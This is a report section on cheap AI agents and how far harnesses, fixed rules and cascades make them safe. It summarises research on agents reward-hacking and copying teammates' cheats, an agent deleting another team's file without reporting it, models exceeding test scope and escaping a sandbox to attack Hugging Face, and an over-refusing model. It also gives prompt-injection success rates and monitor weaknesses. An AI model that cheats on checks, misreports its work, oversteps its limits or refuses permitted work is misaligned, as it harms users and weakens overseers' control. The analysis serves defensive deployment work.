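Two earlier systems that rely on a model in this way did well in their designers' own tests. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a list of permitted calls, with conditions on their arguments, and proposes changes as the task goes on. Code accepts any change that only removes permissions. Changes that add permissions, about 6% of the total, need approval. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the list, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when the system automatically approved every change that added permissions. Shi and colleagues report no meaningful drop in completed tasks.

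The other system, CaMeL, has the model write a whole program from the user's request before it sees any outside data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies security rules at every tool call. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL's designers report that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that someone must first document what every tool returns, because the program has to handle results the model has not yet seen.

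*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) repeated such tests with 15 open models, 13 of which had 1.7 to 12 billion weights. Each model wrote its own policies or programs.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

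Progent cut successful attacks by 71% in this test, compared with 97% in its designers' test, and some attacks still succeeded against 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL remained secure but cut the number of completed tasks by more than half, because a model's program does nothing if it contains errors. Granite 4.2 8B produced no working program in 68% of episodes, and its completion rate fell from 75.3% to 9.3%. Gemma 4 12B could write the programs and completed 53.6% of tasks, down from 81.4%.

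A somewhat larger open model would not have helped. Under Progent, attack success rose from 3.0% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% with the largest. The larger models followed planted instructions more often, and their policies were not tight enough to compensate.

CaMeL's overhead also reduces the saving from using a cheaper model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar ratio for the median task with GPT-4o. In *AttriGuard* (2026), tasks took 105 to 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 to 14 seconds without it.

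Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, uses ordinary code instead of the model to write the rules. The code sorts tools into those that read and those that change something, based on the verbs in their names and documentation. The model must commit to its changes before it reads any outside data. The code then allows a change only if the user's request states every detail that determines whom or what the change affects. No attack succeeded, but the system is very strict. For the refund, it would stop and ask the user to confirm Dana's account, because the request does not name her. Such questions counted as failures in the experiment, though they caused only a small part of the drop in completed tasks. More often, a small model's advance plan left out a necessary action or included a wrong one.

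### Writing the rules once

A company whose agent does one kind of job does not need a new policy for every request. It can have a frontier model draft one policy, have a person correct it, and keep it fixed while the cheap model does the work. Companies seem to do this in practice. A survey, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found four research systems that change their policies during a task, but no production systems that do this.

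Writing these rules takes moderate effort. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted policies for airline, retail and telecom customer service, and people reviewed and corrected them. The final policies had 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of code. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned an airline's policy document into 16 rules in a single call. Those rules passed 32 of 33 tests that the researchers wrote by hand.

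Other drafts have been much worse, so review matters. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model working in one pass made mistakes in 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something. A typical mistake gave every nurse a permission meant only for the assigned nurse. Such a rule runs without an error, so only a test with a nurse who should be refused would reveal the mistake. Drafts can also be too strict. *ActGov* (2026) compared policies written by several models and found that attacks almost never succeeded under any of them, but the number of tasks agents could complete varied substantially.

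Fixed rules can also prevent honest mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's customer-service policy into code and tested three models on 50 tasks, four times each. All the agents had the written policy in their instructions, with or without the code. Enforcement raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5%, and the checks added less than a millisecond each. It helped the weakest of the three most:

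| Agent | Success without → with rules | Success in all four attempts, without → with | Cost per attempt with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 34.0% → 62.0% | $0.114 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 72.0% | $0.507 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 68.0% | $0.178 |

GPT-5.2 with rules came within two points of Claude Opus 4.5 without them on both measures, at less than a quarter of the cost. These were all frontier models, so the result may not carry over to much weaker ones. Four attempts at 50 tasks also leave a good deal of noise, which may explain Gemini's decline. But the mechanism should suit cheap models, because the agent learns from a denial which rule it was about to break while it can still do something else. The gain was smaller on retail tasks, where average success rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. The code blocked actions there about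 as often, in roughly a fifth of task-model pairs, but success in those pairs rose by 8 points instead of 31.

Fixed rules work less well for open-ended tasks. When Palumbo and colleagues wrote one policy for all of AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the task completion rate also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. As with harness adaptation, the gains are largest when new tasks resemble earlier ones.

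### Two small models behind fixed rules

Aljumaily and colleagues tested enforcement on two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are well behind current ones. The agents worked on 13 simulated office and industrial tasks with 12 tools. At each level of enforcement, each model ran 156 episodes with planted instructions and 78 without.

| Enforcement | Attacks carried out, 1.5B | Attacks carried out, 7B | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks completed, 7B |
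|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Careful checks on arguments | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Permissions specific to the task | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |

Under the strictest rules, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the code stopped nearly all of these calls. The smaller model also completed more ordinary tasks with the rules than without them. Without them, it took unauthorised actions in 40% of ordinary episodes, even with no attacker. The rules blocked those actions, and the agent could continue working.

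These are good results for very weak models, but the test was favourable to the defence. The researchers used the same definition of authorised actions to write the strictest rules and to score the outcome, so the rules were complete by design, whereas a real company's rules will leave something out. The attacks were also fixed texts that did not adapt to the defence.

The study tested stronger attackers only in simulation. There, an attacker who fully controls the model and tries everything gets some unauthorised action past the strictest rules in 23% of episodes, but never one of the most harmful kind. The findings on human approval and reviewer fatigue also come only from simulation. The simulated model was built so that defences inside the prompt weaken under repeated attempts, but the 7B model's real results contradicted this for the strongest such defence. The simulated numbers are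 therefore useful mainly for comparing designs.

A rule that compares text too loosely can look fine until someone tries to get around it. In a further test, which used no language model, the researchers sent 33 disguised versions of forbidden calls through the enforcement code. A tool list let 27 through, simple argument checks 18, careful checks 6 and task-specific permissions 1.

### What the rules let through

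Every attack that passed the strictest rules in the two-model test used the same task. The agent had to write a report on the pressure in a piece of equipment, and the planted text made it write a false one. The rules permitted writing the report, so the code did not block the false version. The 7B model's 12 failures amount to every attempt at that task.

Of the attacks that Sapien failed to block, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended mainly on the meaning of permitted content, such as the body of a message or the text of a file. Sapien can use a language model for narrow checks on such content, for example whether an email faithfully summarises a document. These checks can only tighten the policy, so fooling the model does not permit actions that the policy otherwise blocks, but they have the same weaknesses as any model judge. Sapien's rules do not cover the agent's final reply,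 because it involves no tool call.

A cheap model can make the same kind of mistake without an attacker. If two people sent money last week, the refund policy would allow a payment to either of them, because an accurate policy for a vague request is loose. "Handle my inbox" would need an even looser policy, since almost any email action could be part of it. For routine work, a company can avoid much of this with a form that asks for the transaction number.

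A third gap is that rules have trouble controlling broad tools. A rule can easily check a payment's recipient and amount against a list, but it cannot easily determine what an arbitrary piece of code will do, and a tool that runs code can often do what every other tool does. Tiffany and colleagues switched off Toolathlon's tool for running Python and required explicit limits on shell commands. Many coding agents cannot work without such tools, so they depend more on a sandbox that limits which files and networks the code can reach.

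### Narrow tools and reversible actions

Changing a tool is often easier than writing a clever rule for it. A payment tool that accepts any recipient and any amount needs a policy that stores the transaction list. A refund tool that accepts only a transaction number can look up the sender and the amount itself. The agent can still refund the wrong payment, but it cannot send money to a stranger or change the amount. This protection does not depend on a model writing a policy, and it works equally well after the agent's model is replaced. A narrow tool also has fewer arguments for a weak model to get wrong.

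Making actions reversible helps with mistakes that no rule can catch. An agent can save a draft instead of sending an email, move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it, or put a refund in a queue that pays out the next morning. The delay gives a verifier time to inspect each action before it takes effect. Delay doesn't work when a customer needs an answer at once, and it only postpones the harm if nobody checks the queue.

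Both measures reduce the loss from a failure, which often decided the cost comparison. For website administration, the break-even loss was $5.94, or just under twelve minutes of work at $30 an hour. If the shop logged the agent's changes and could restore an earlier version, finding and fixing a mistake might take four minutes, or $2. The cheap model's 31 extra mistakes per hundred tasks would then cost about 62 cents per task, well below the $1.85 it saves. Even a few very expensive mistakes, such as deleting a customer database, could wipe out that saving, so the shop should first remove the agent's ability to make them.

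## How much safe behaviour depends on the model

A rule that blocks payments to strangers does not prevent a misleading report, a false claim that a job is finished, or a danger that no rule covers. Researchers disagree about where good behaviour in such cases comes from. If safety is a property of the whole system and the model is a replaceable part, a deployer with good controls can choose a model on price and accuracy alone. But if honesty, restraint and judgement come from a model's training, a cheaper model may be less trustworthy in ways the controls do not address.

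### One harness around ten models

The most direct evidence for replaceable models comes from *The Harness Is the Contract*, a Flinders University report on AI for Australian regulators (Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). It starts with Robodebt, an automated government scheme that raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The report argues that a better model would not have prevented this, and that the scheme lacked a separate layer of software to make its rules visible and send doubtful cases to a caseworker.

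The test of such a layer used 146 questions that residents or officials in South Australia might ask, on subjects such as court procedure, mental-health crises and bushfire preparation. A good system should refuse 16 of them. Ten models from five companies responded to all 146, ranging from the very small Ministral 3B to Claude Opus 4.7.

Given only the question, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.3% of the questions and GPT-5.4-mini refused 1.4%, a spread of 95.9 percentage points. The researchers then ran every model in the same harness, which is about 3,000 lines of code. The harness adds instructions to the prompt based on the question's subject and risk, and limits the search for evidence to a register of 951 government sources. The model must also fill in a form that lists its sources and states whether it refuses and whether a person should take over. With the harness, refusal rates ranged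 from 6.8% to 28.8%, a spread of 21.9 points.

Opus changed the most. With the harness, its refusal rate on the 56 low-risk questions, all of which it should have answered, fell from 92.9% to zero. One likely reason is that the harness includes an instruction to every model to prefer a limited answer to a refusal. The harness also improved honesty in a narrow sense. In a separate test designed to elicit invented official documents, the rate of inventions fell from 23.3% to 3.3% according to one judge, or to 6.7% under a stricter method with three judges.

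GPT-4.1-mini, a compact model, scored highest at deciding what to refuse. Its F1 score was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for Opus and 0.72 for the open Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of a model's refusals that were right with the share of the 16 dangerous questions that it refused. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that a regulator should certify the harness and treat the model as the replaceable part.

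GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than Opus but missed more of the questions it should have refused. There were 16 such questions, and its score works out to 13 correct refusals, three misses and one unnecessary refusal. Opus's figures work out to 16 correct refusals and eight unnecessary ones. An agency that worries more about a harmful answer than about an annoyed citizen should therefore prefer Opus. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.73 to 0.97 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.64 to 0.92 for Opus).

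The better of two ordinary search setups, which had access to the same sources but no policy instructions, cut the spread to 34.9 points, about four-fifths of the reduction achieved with the full harness. Much of the spread also comes from one model. Excluding Opus reduces it from about 58 points to 22.

### Questions that came with labels

The harness used information that a harness in real use would not have. Each test question carried labels for its risk level, whether a system should refuse it and whether a person should take over, and the harness used these labels to write the prompt. If the right response was to refuse, the harness added the words "Refuse unsafe requests", followed by an instruction to mark the refusal on the form. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclose this and describe the added text as help with the format. But it is also an instruction to refuse, and it appeared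 only on the questions where refusing was correct.

In a real service, a classifier would have to label the questions, and it would probably be another model with its own errors. If it missed a quarter of the dangerous questions, four of the 16 would reach the answering model without the extra instruction. The deployer therefore still has to provide the judgement, though some of it has moved from answering questions to labelling them.

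The researchers repeated part of their analysis on the 103 questions that triggered none of the label-based instructions. Refusal rates still converged, by a factor of 5.2 compared with 4.4 on the full set of 146. The researchers also measured how far each pair of models agreed about which questions to refuse, dividing the number both refused by the number at least one refused. The harness raised average agreement from 0.186 to 0.326 on the full set but lowered it from 0.127 to 0.105 on the 103 questions.

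No system should refuse any of those 103 questions, so the models could only have agreed on mistakes, and less agreement there does no harm. But the reversal suggests that much of the overall rise came from the other 43 questions, where the labels gave every model the same cue. The F1 scores cannot be checked this way because every question that deserved a refusal had a label.

The harness also left the model an important decision, which was when to escalate a question to a person. Fourteen questions needed a person, and the prompt for each included a reminder about marking the escalation. GPT-4.1-mini marked only four of the 14. GPT-5.5 marked 13, but it also marked about 29 questions that did not need a person. Their F1 scores for escalation are almost identical, at 0.44 and 0.46, but GPT-4.1-mini would leave ten cases without the help they needed, while GPT-5.5 would send staff about three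 times as many cases as necessary. A form can make every model say whether a person should take over, but the quality of the answer still depends on the model.

### Scaffolds designed for the task

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a bare model's safety scores still hold once developers put the model in a scaffold. Gringras ran six leading models on four benchmarks, which test for social bias, untruthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In a multi-agent scaffold, several agents contribute to the answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate worker and combines the results. Gringras registered the main analysis in advance and scored 60,112 responses.

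The type of scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. ReAct and the multi-agent design each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin Gringras set in advance for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or roughly one extra failure in every 14 responses.

The map-reduce result probably came from how the benchmark questions were split up. Many are multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. The workers then wrote free-form answers, which a final step converted into choices. Question format alone can change a safety score substantially. On sycophancy, the same questions scored 19.6 points higher in open form than in multiple-choice form, although the two forms also used different scoring methods. Some of the 7.3 points may therefore reflect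 a change in what the test measured, with little change in how the model would treat a real user.

The small pooled effects average over large effects in opposite directions. On identical sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, an average change of only 1 point. A deployer cannot conclude from the 0.5% figure that a scaffold is harmless for a particular model, or that the model explains the remaining variation.

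Gringras's study and the Flinders report answer different questions, so their results need not conflict. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues built their harness to change what models refuse and which sources they trust. The scaffolds in Gringras's study organise work, so any effect on safety is a side effect. A company has no reason to expect better behaviour from moving its model into a new task scaffold, but protective instructions can change the particular behaviour they address. Gringras also cites an experiment by Rosser and Foerster, who searched for multi-agent scaffolds that would improve safety and reported a 79.4% gain.

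Both studies mainly tested how models answer questions. Neither gave an agent a task it could finish more easily by breaking the rules, and the case for training depends largely on what models do when given such tasks.

### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking means satisfying the check on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models engaged in reward hacking. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then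 finished without filing a report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but noise of that size cannot explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The scenarios presumably offer more chances to cheat than ordinary office work, so 62.8% is not an estimate of the share of invoices that Gemini 3.8 Flash would falsify. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

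Cheating is a particular problem for a cheap system that relies on checks and retries, because a cheat is a wrong answer that suits the verifier. Take a model that is right 60% of the time, with a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Retrying can bring its accuracy to about 97%. Now suppose that a quarter of its wrong answers (10% of all attempts) are cheats, and that the verifier accepts 80% of those. The share of accepted answers that are correct becomes

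$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.60}{0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.10} \approx 86\%$$

The model is no less accurate than before, but more than four times as many of the accepted answers are wrong. A deployer who measured the verifier on honest mistakes would not expect this increase.

Rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop other agents from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when the only change was to label it as rejected. In another test, where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat,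 34% cheated.

The cheating also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. All six models were frontier models, so the problem is not limited to cheap ones. Deleting rejected work from any record that other agents can read is a simple precaution. It may also be worth doing when one agent retries its own task, although Vaid studied teams.

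### Resistance to planted instructions

Safe behaviour also includes resisting prompt injection. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on its instructions, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The model scored 97.13% when the attack was in outside material that the agent had to read, such as an email or a web page.

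A failure rate of 2.87% is low for one attack, but an attacker can send many. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 24 attempts would give the attacker roughly even odds of succeeding at least once. An agent that reads messages from strangers and can move money therefore needs limits on its actions, even if it runs on a frontier model. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. One of those models is Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has broken.

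Aljumaily et al. and Xu et al. tested small Qwen models and found that the larger ones followed planted instructions more often. A model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's. This pattern may not hold for frontier models, which developers train specifically to resist prompt injection.

In a public attack competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra least often of the 24 models, in 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL most often, in 11.4%. Terra was the middle model in the GPT-5.6 range, so GPT-6.1 Terra was probably not OpenAI's most expensive model. These competitions collect both prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to talk a model out of its rules), so the figures are only indirect evidence about injection. Nemotron also did badly on a separate test of indirect injection, for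 which Faisal reports a 94.3% success rate for attackers, apparently counting up to 15 attempts at each target.

Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on the same test, although they cheated more often than OpenAI's. A model's resistance to attackers is evidently a poor guide to its honesty when no attacker is present. Gringras reached a similar conclusion about combining four benchmarks into one safety score. The combined score had an estimated reliability of 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too uncertain to support a deployment decision.

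### Price or training

Cheating rates don't track price very well, so a buyer can't simply assume that a cheaper model is riskier. GPT-6.2 Sol and the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra were within half a percentage point of each other. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Grok 4.7, a closed commercial model, cheated more often than all four open-weight models, and the best of those cheated slightly less often than Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

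Two inexpensive models can also behave very differently. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* tested agents on tasks that became impossible to complete honestly. GPT-5-mini consistently cheated, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely did. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this. Llama may also have cheated less partly because it was worse at finding ways to cheat.

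The clearest evidence that training matters comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model of the same class as the company's expensive Opus models on many tasks whose checks it could exploit. The model learned to cheat on those tasks and then misbehaved on others too. The researchers think an ordinary training run could plausibly produce a similar result without their efforts to prevent and detect cheating. An expensive model can therefore learn to misbehave if its developer doesn't work to prevent it.

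Size and price may still matter. The richest laboratories spend heavily on both capability and safety training, and a cheap model may be older or may have missed the latest improvements. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, belongs to an earlier generation than the Gemini 4 models, so its 62.8% reflects its age as well as its place in Google's range. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of price, because none compares a cheap and an expensive model that had received the same safety training. Still, the differences between generations and between laboratories are so large that price looks like a poor guide to safe behaviour. A buyer should look up the particular model's results, and treat the safety of a cheap model with no published results as unknown.

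A bad result on one measure doesn't necessarily rule out a model. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often in Gray Swan's test, but when it wrote its own rules for Sapien, it blocked almost as many attacks on short tasks as Claude Opus 5. It would be a poor choice for unsupervised work that only a test can check, but its cheating rate might matter much less for a narrow job under tight rules, with an independent check of the records.

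### Capable models that work around limits

A frontier model still needs external limits, because capable models also break rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests on five frontier models, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a test or takes a forbidden action. Its researchers did not prompt any model to cheat. They had another language model read each agent's full reasoning and actions, and they treat the measured rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss things. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. Asking an agent whether it kept to the rules is therefore a weak control, even with a very good model.

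More capable models can break rules more often than their predecessors. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond what a cybersecurity evaluation allowed more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, although completing the evaluation was its only task. All the actions were simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts without safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have improved the model, or the two tests may measure different tendencies.

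Similar things have happened outside simulations. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a security benchmark escaped an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October, describes cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but still added an external control, even though it can retrain its own model: it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

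These incidents complicate the choice between models because a weaker model is more likely to blunder into a forbidden action but probably less able to find a gap in a sandbox or disguise what it has done. The same enforcement code may therefore contain a weaker model more securely than a frontier one. This is an inference from how the controls work, and it doesn't apply to harm from content the controls permit, such as a false report.

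The way a control blocks an agent may also affect what the agent does next. In a review of recent evidence, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when something blocks an easier path. A harness that refuses an action should therefore leave the agent an honest way to finish, because an agent that can finish only by passing the test has a stronger reason to cheat. The harness can tell the agent which condition the action failed to meet, as Sapien does, and it can accept "I could not complete this" as a valid result.

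### What a harness can impose, detect or leave to the model

A harness's ability to secure a behaviour depends mostly on whether someone can describe the behaviour in advance and code can observe it. In the case of the agent that deleted another team's build file, a rule could have restricted deletions to files that the agent's own team created, but only if the company had already thought of this danger. Otherwise, only the agent's caution could have prevented the loss. Part of a deployer's work is to turn such cases into rules as they come to light, which makes the system less dependent on the model over time.

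Deployers can also improve detection. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known shortcuts into computer tasks so that software can record when an agent takes one. A deployer could do the same in its own tests and count how often a candidate model takes the shortcuts, without relying on another model to judge. For live work, it may help to keep the agent's reasoning where the provider makes it available. In the experiments with GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, a monitor that read both reasoning and actions could be more effective than one that read only actions.

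The table sorts the main behaviours by how far a harness can secure them.

| Behaviour | What a harness can do | How, and what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Using a required format | Impose it | Code rejects anything else, though a correct form can contain a wrong answer |
| Citing only approved sources | Impose it | Code compares each citation with a register; the source may still not support the claim |
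| Keeping to permitted tools, recipients and amounts | Impose it | Code blocks every other call, as long as all calls pass through it |
| Waiting for approval before an irreversible action | Impose it | The harness holds the action until a person decides |
| Refusing known kinds of dangerous request | Impose it on requests it recognises | A classifier has to spot the request first |
| Reporting finished work truthfully | Detect many failures | Code compares the report with the records |
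| Completing a task without cheating | Detect some failures | Hidden tests and monitors catch some cheats and miss others |
| Ignoring planted text when writing permitted content | Detect some failures | A model judge can compare the content with its source, but an attacker may fool the judge too |
| Recognising that an unfamiliar case needs a person | Cannot supply it | Rules cover listed cases; GPT-4.1-mini missed ten of 14 even with a reminder |
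| Choosing correctly between contradictory documents | Cannot supply it | Someone must settle the conflict before code can apply the answer |
| Noticing a danger that nobody has listed | Cannot supply it | Reversible actions limit the damage |
| Admitting a mistake that left no trace in the records | Cannot supply it | Nothing outside the model shows that there is anything to admit |

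## Sending difficult cases to a stronger model or a person

Even in a well-adapted harness with tight limits, a cheap model will meet cases it cannot handle. An organisation can send those cases to a frontier model or a person and leave the rest with the cheap model, but it is hard to tell which cases to send.

A router chooses a model before the work starts, based only on the request. A cascade gives every case to the cheap model first and escalates if the attempt shows a warning sign. A router avoids paying for failed attempts by the cheap model, but it has less evidence about how difficult a case is. For example, a request to change one price may look simple until the agent finds three products with the same name.

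*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) credits FrugalGPT, an early system, with making cascades popular. FrugalGPT learns how confident each of several commercial models has to be before the system accepts its answer. RouteLLM, an early router, learns from data on which answers people preferred. Newer systems combine cascades and routers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes "cascade routing", which picks the most suitable model at each step and can skip or reorder models. Cascade routing outperformed both simpler designs, and its developers identify the system's estimate of answer quality as the critical factor.

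### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, every case incurs the cost of a cheap attempt, and the share *e* that escalates also incurs the cost of the frontier model:

$$\text{cost per task} = c_{\text{cheap}} + e\,c_{\text{frontier}}$$

The escalation rate depends on the check that triggers it. If the cheap model succeeds with probability *p*, and the check flags a share *d* of its failures and a share *g* of its successes, then

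$$e = d\,(1-p) + g\,p$$

A task can still fail in two ways. The check may miss a wrong answer, or the frontier model may fail on a case it receives. If the second happens on a share *q* of escalated cases,

$$\text{failure rate} = (1-d)(1-p) + e\,q$$

In Yang and colleagues' figures for website administration, Gemma in its adapted harness succeeded on 45.6% of tasks at $0.165 per task, and Gemini succeeded on 76.7% at $2.011. If a free check flagged 80% of Gemma's failures and 10% of its successes, about 43.5 failures and 4.6 successes out of every hundred tasks would go to Gemini, or 48% of the total. The average cost would then be $0.165 + 0.481 × $2.011, or about $1.13 per task.

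| System | Cost per task | Tasks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma alone | $0.165 | 54.4% |
| Cascade, if Gemini fails on 23.3% of escalated tasks | $1.13 | 22% |
| Cascade, if Gemini fails on 40% of escalated tasks | $1.13 | 30% |
| Gemini alone | $2.011 | 23.3% |

In the second row, the cascade is cheaper than Gemini and slightly more accurate. But that result depends on Gemini doing as well on escalated tasks as on average ones, which is unlikely because the cascade selects difficult tasks to escalate. The 40% in the third row is about what one would expect if Gemma fails every task that Gemini fails. Gemini's 23.3 failures per hundred tasks would then all be among Gemma's 54.4. If the check is equally likely to flag any of Gemma's failures, Gemini would fail about 39% of the tasks it received.

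Even at 40%, the cascade may be a good choice. It saves 88 cents per task compared with Gemini and fails on about seven more tasks in every hundred, so the break-even loss per failure is about $13, compared with $5.94 for Gemma alone.

Because Gemma is so much cheaper than Gemini, its wasted attempts add little to the total cost. A router that sent the same 48% of tasks straight to Gemini would save only another 8 cents per task, and the cascade stays cheaper than Gemini alone until it escalates 92% of tasks. If the cheap model cost half as much as the frontier model, that limit would be 50%, and a router would be more attractive. The calculation also assumes that Gemma's attempt left the shop unchanged. If Gemma has already changed the wrong price, somebody has to undo that before Gemini starts, which is another reason to keep changes as drafts until they pass the check.

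### Why the warning sign is the weak part

If the check flagged only half of Gemma's failures, the cascade would cost about $0.80 per task instead of $1.13, but about 40% of tasks would fail instead of 30%. A team that watches only its spending would therefore mistake a worse check for an improvement.

The easiest sign to collect is the model's own confidence, either as a number it writes when asked or as the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) notes that confidence thresholds have a well-documented calibration problem. A model that reports 90% confidence may be right far less often. On synthetic arithmetic questions, Pishehvar and colleagues found that word probabilities did worse than chance as a warning sign in four measurements. Asking the model directly whether to escalate can also fail, as it did with GPT-4.1-mini in the Flinders University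 test.

Disagreement between repeated answers is often a better sign. Pishehvar and colleagues asked a small model each question several times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group *c*. Ten matching answers score zero, and the score rises as the answers diverge. They tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they compared a problem the small model got wrong with one it got right, the wrong one had the higher score about 87% of the time. Escalating by this score gave up to nine points more accuracy than escalating the same number of problems at random.

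This should suit cheap models whose failures are erratic, but it misses any mistake that a model makes every time. It can also cost more than it saves. If the frontier model costs $\gamma$ times as much per attempt as the cheap one, and the system makes *k* cheap attempts at every task, a cascade is cheaper than the frontier model alone only when

$$k + e\gamma < \gamma, \quad \text{or} \quad k < (1-e)\,\gamma$$

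Gemini costs about 12 times as much as Gemma on the website tasks. At a 48% escalation rate, the shop could run Gemma up to six times per task and still spend less than it would on Gemini alone. The large model in the GSM8K test was also about 12 times the size of the small one. If cost is proportional to size, a cascade that runs the small model ten times per problem could escalate only one problem in six before it cost as much as using the large model alone.

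A company that runs an open model can also use the model's internal representations to decide which cases to escalate. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) does this with the weak model's representations. It needs no labelled answers and uses the strong model's text outputs only during training. This is rarely possible with a closed model, whose provider returns only text.

### When escalation does not help

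Even a perfect sign that the cheaper model has failed doesn't show that a stronger model would succeed. Both models get easy cases right and very hard ones wrong, so escalation helps only with cases in between. Pishehvar and colleagues encountered this problem with PopQA, a set of factual questions. Both models lacked the necessary knowledge, which made escalation the wrong remedy, so the researchers stopped testing warning signs on PopQA. Looking up the answers would probably have helped more.

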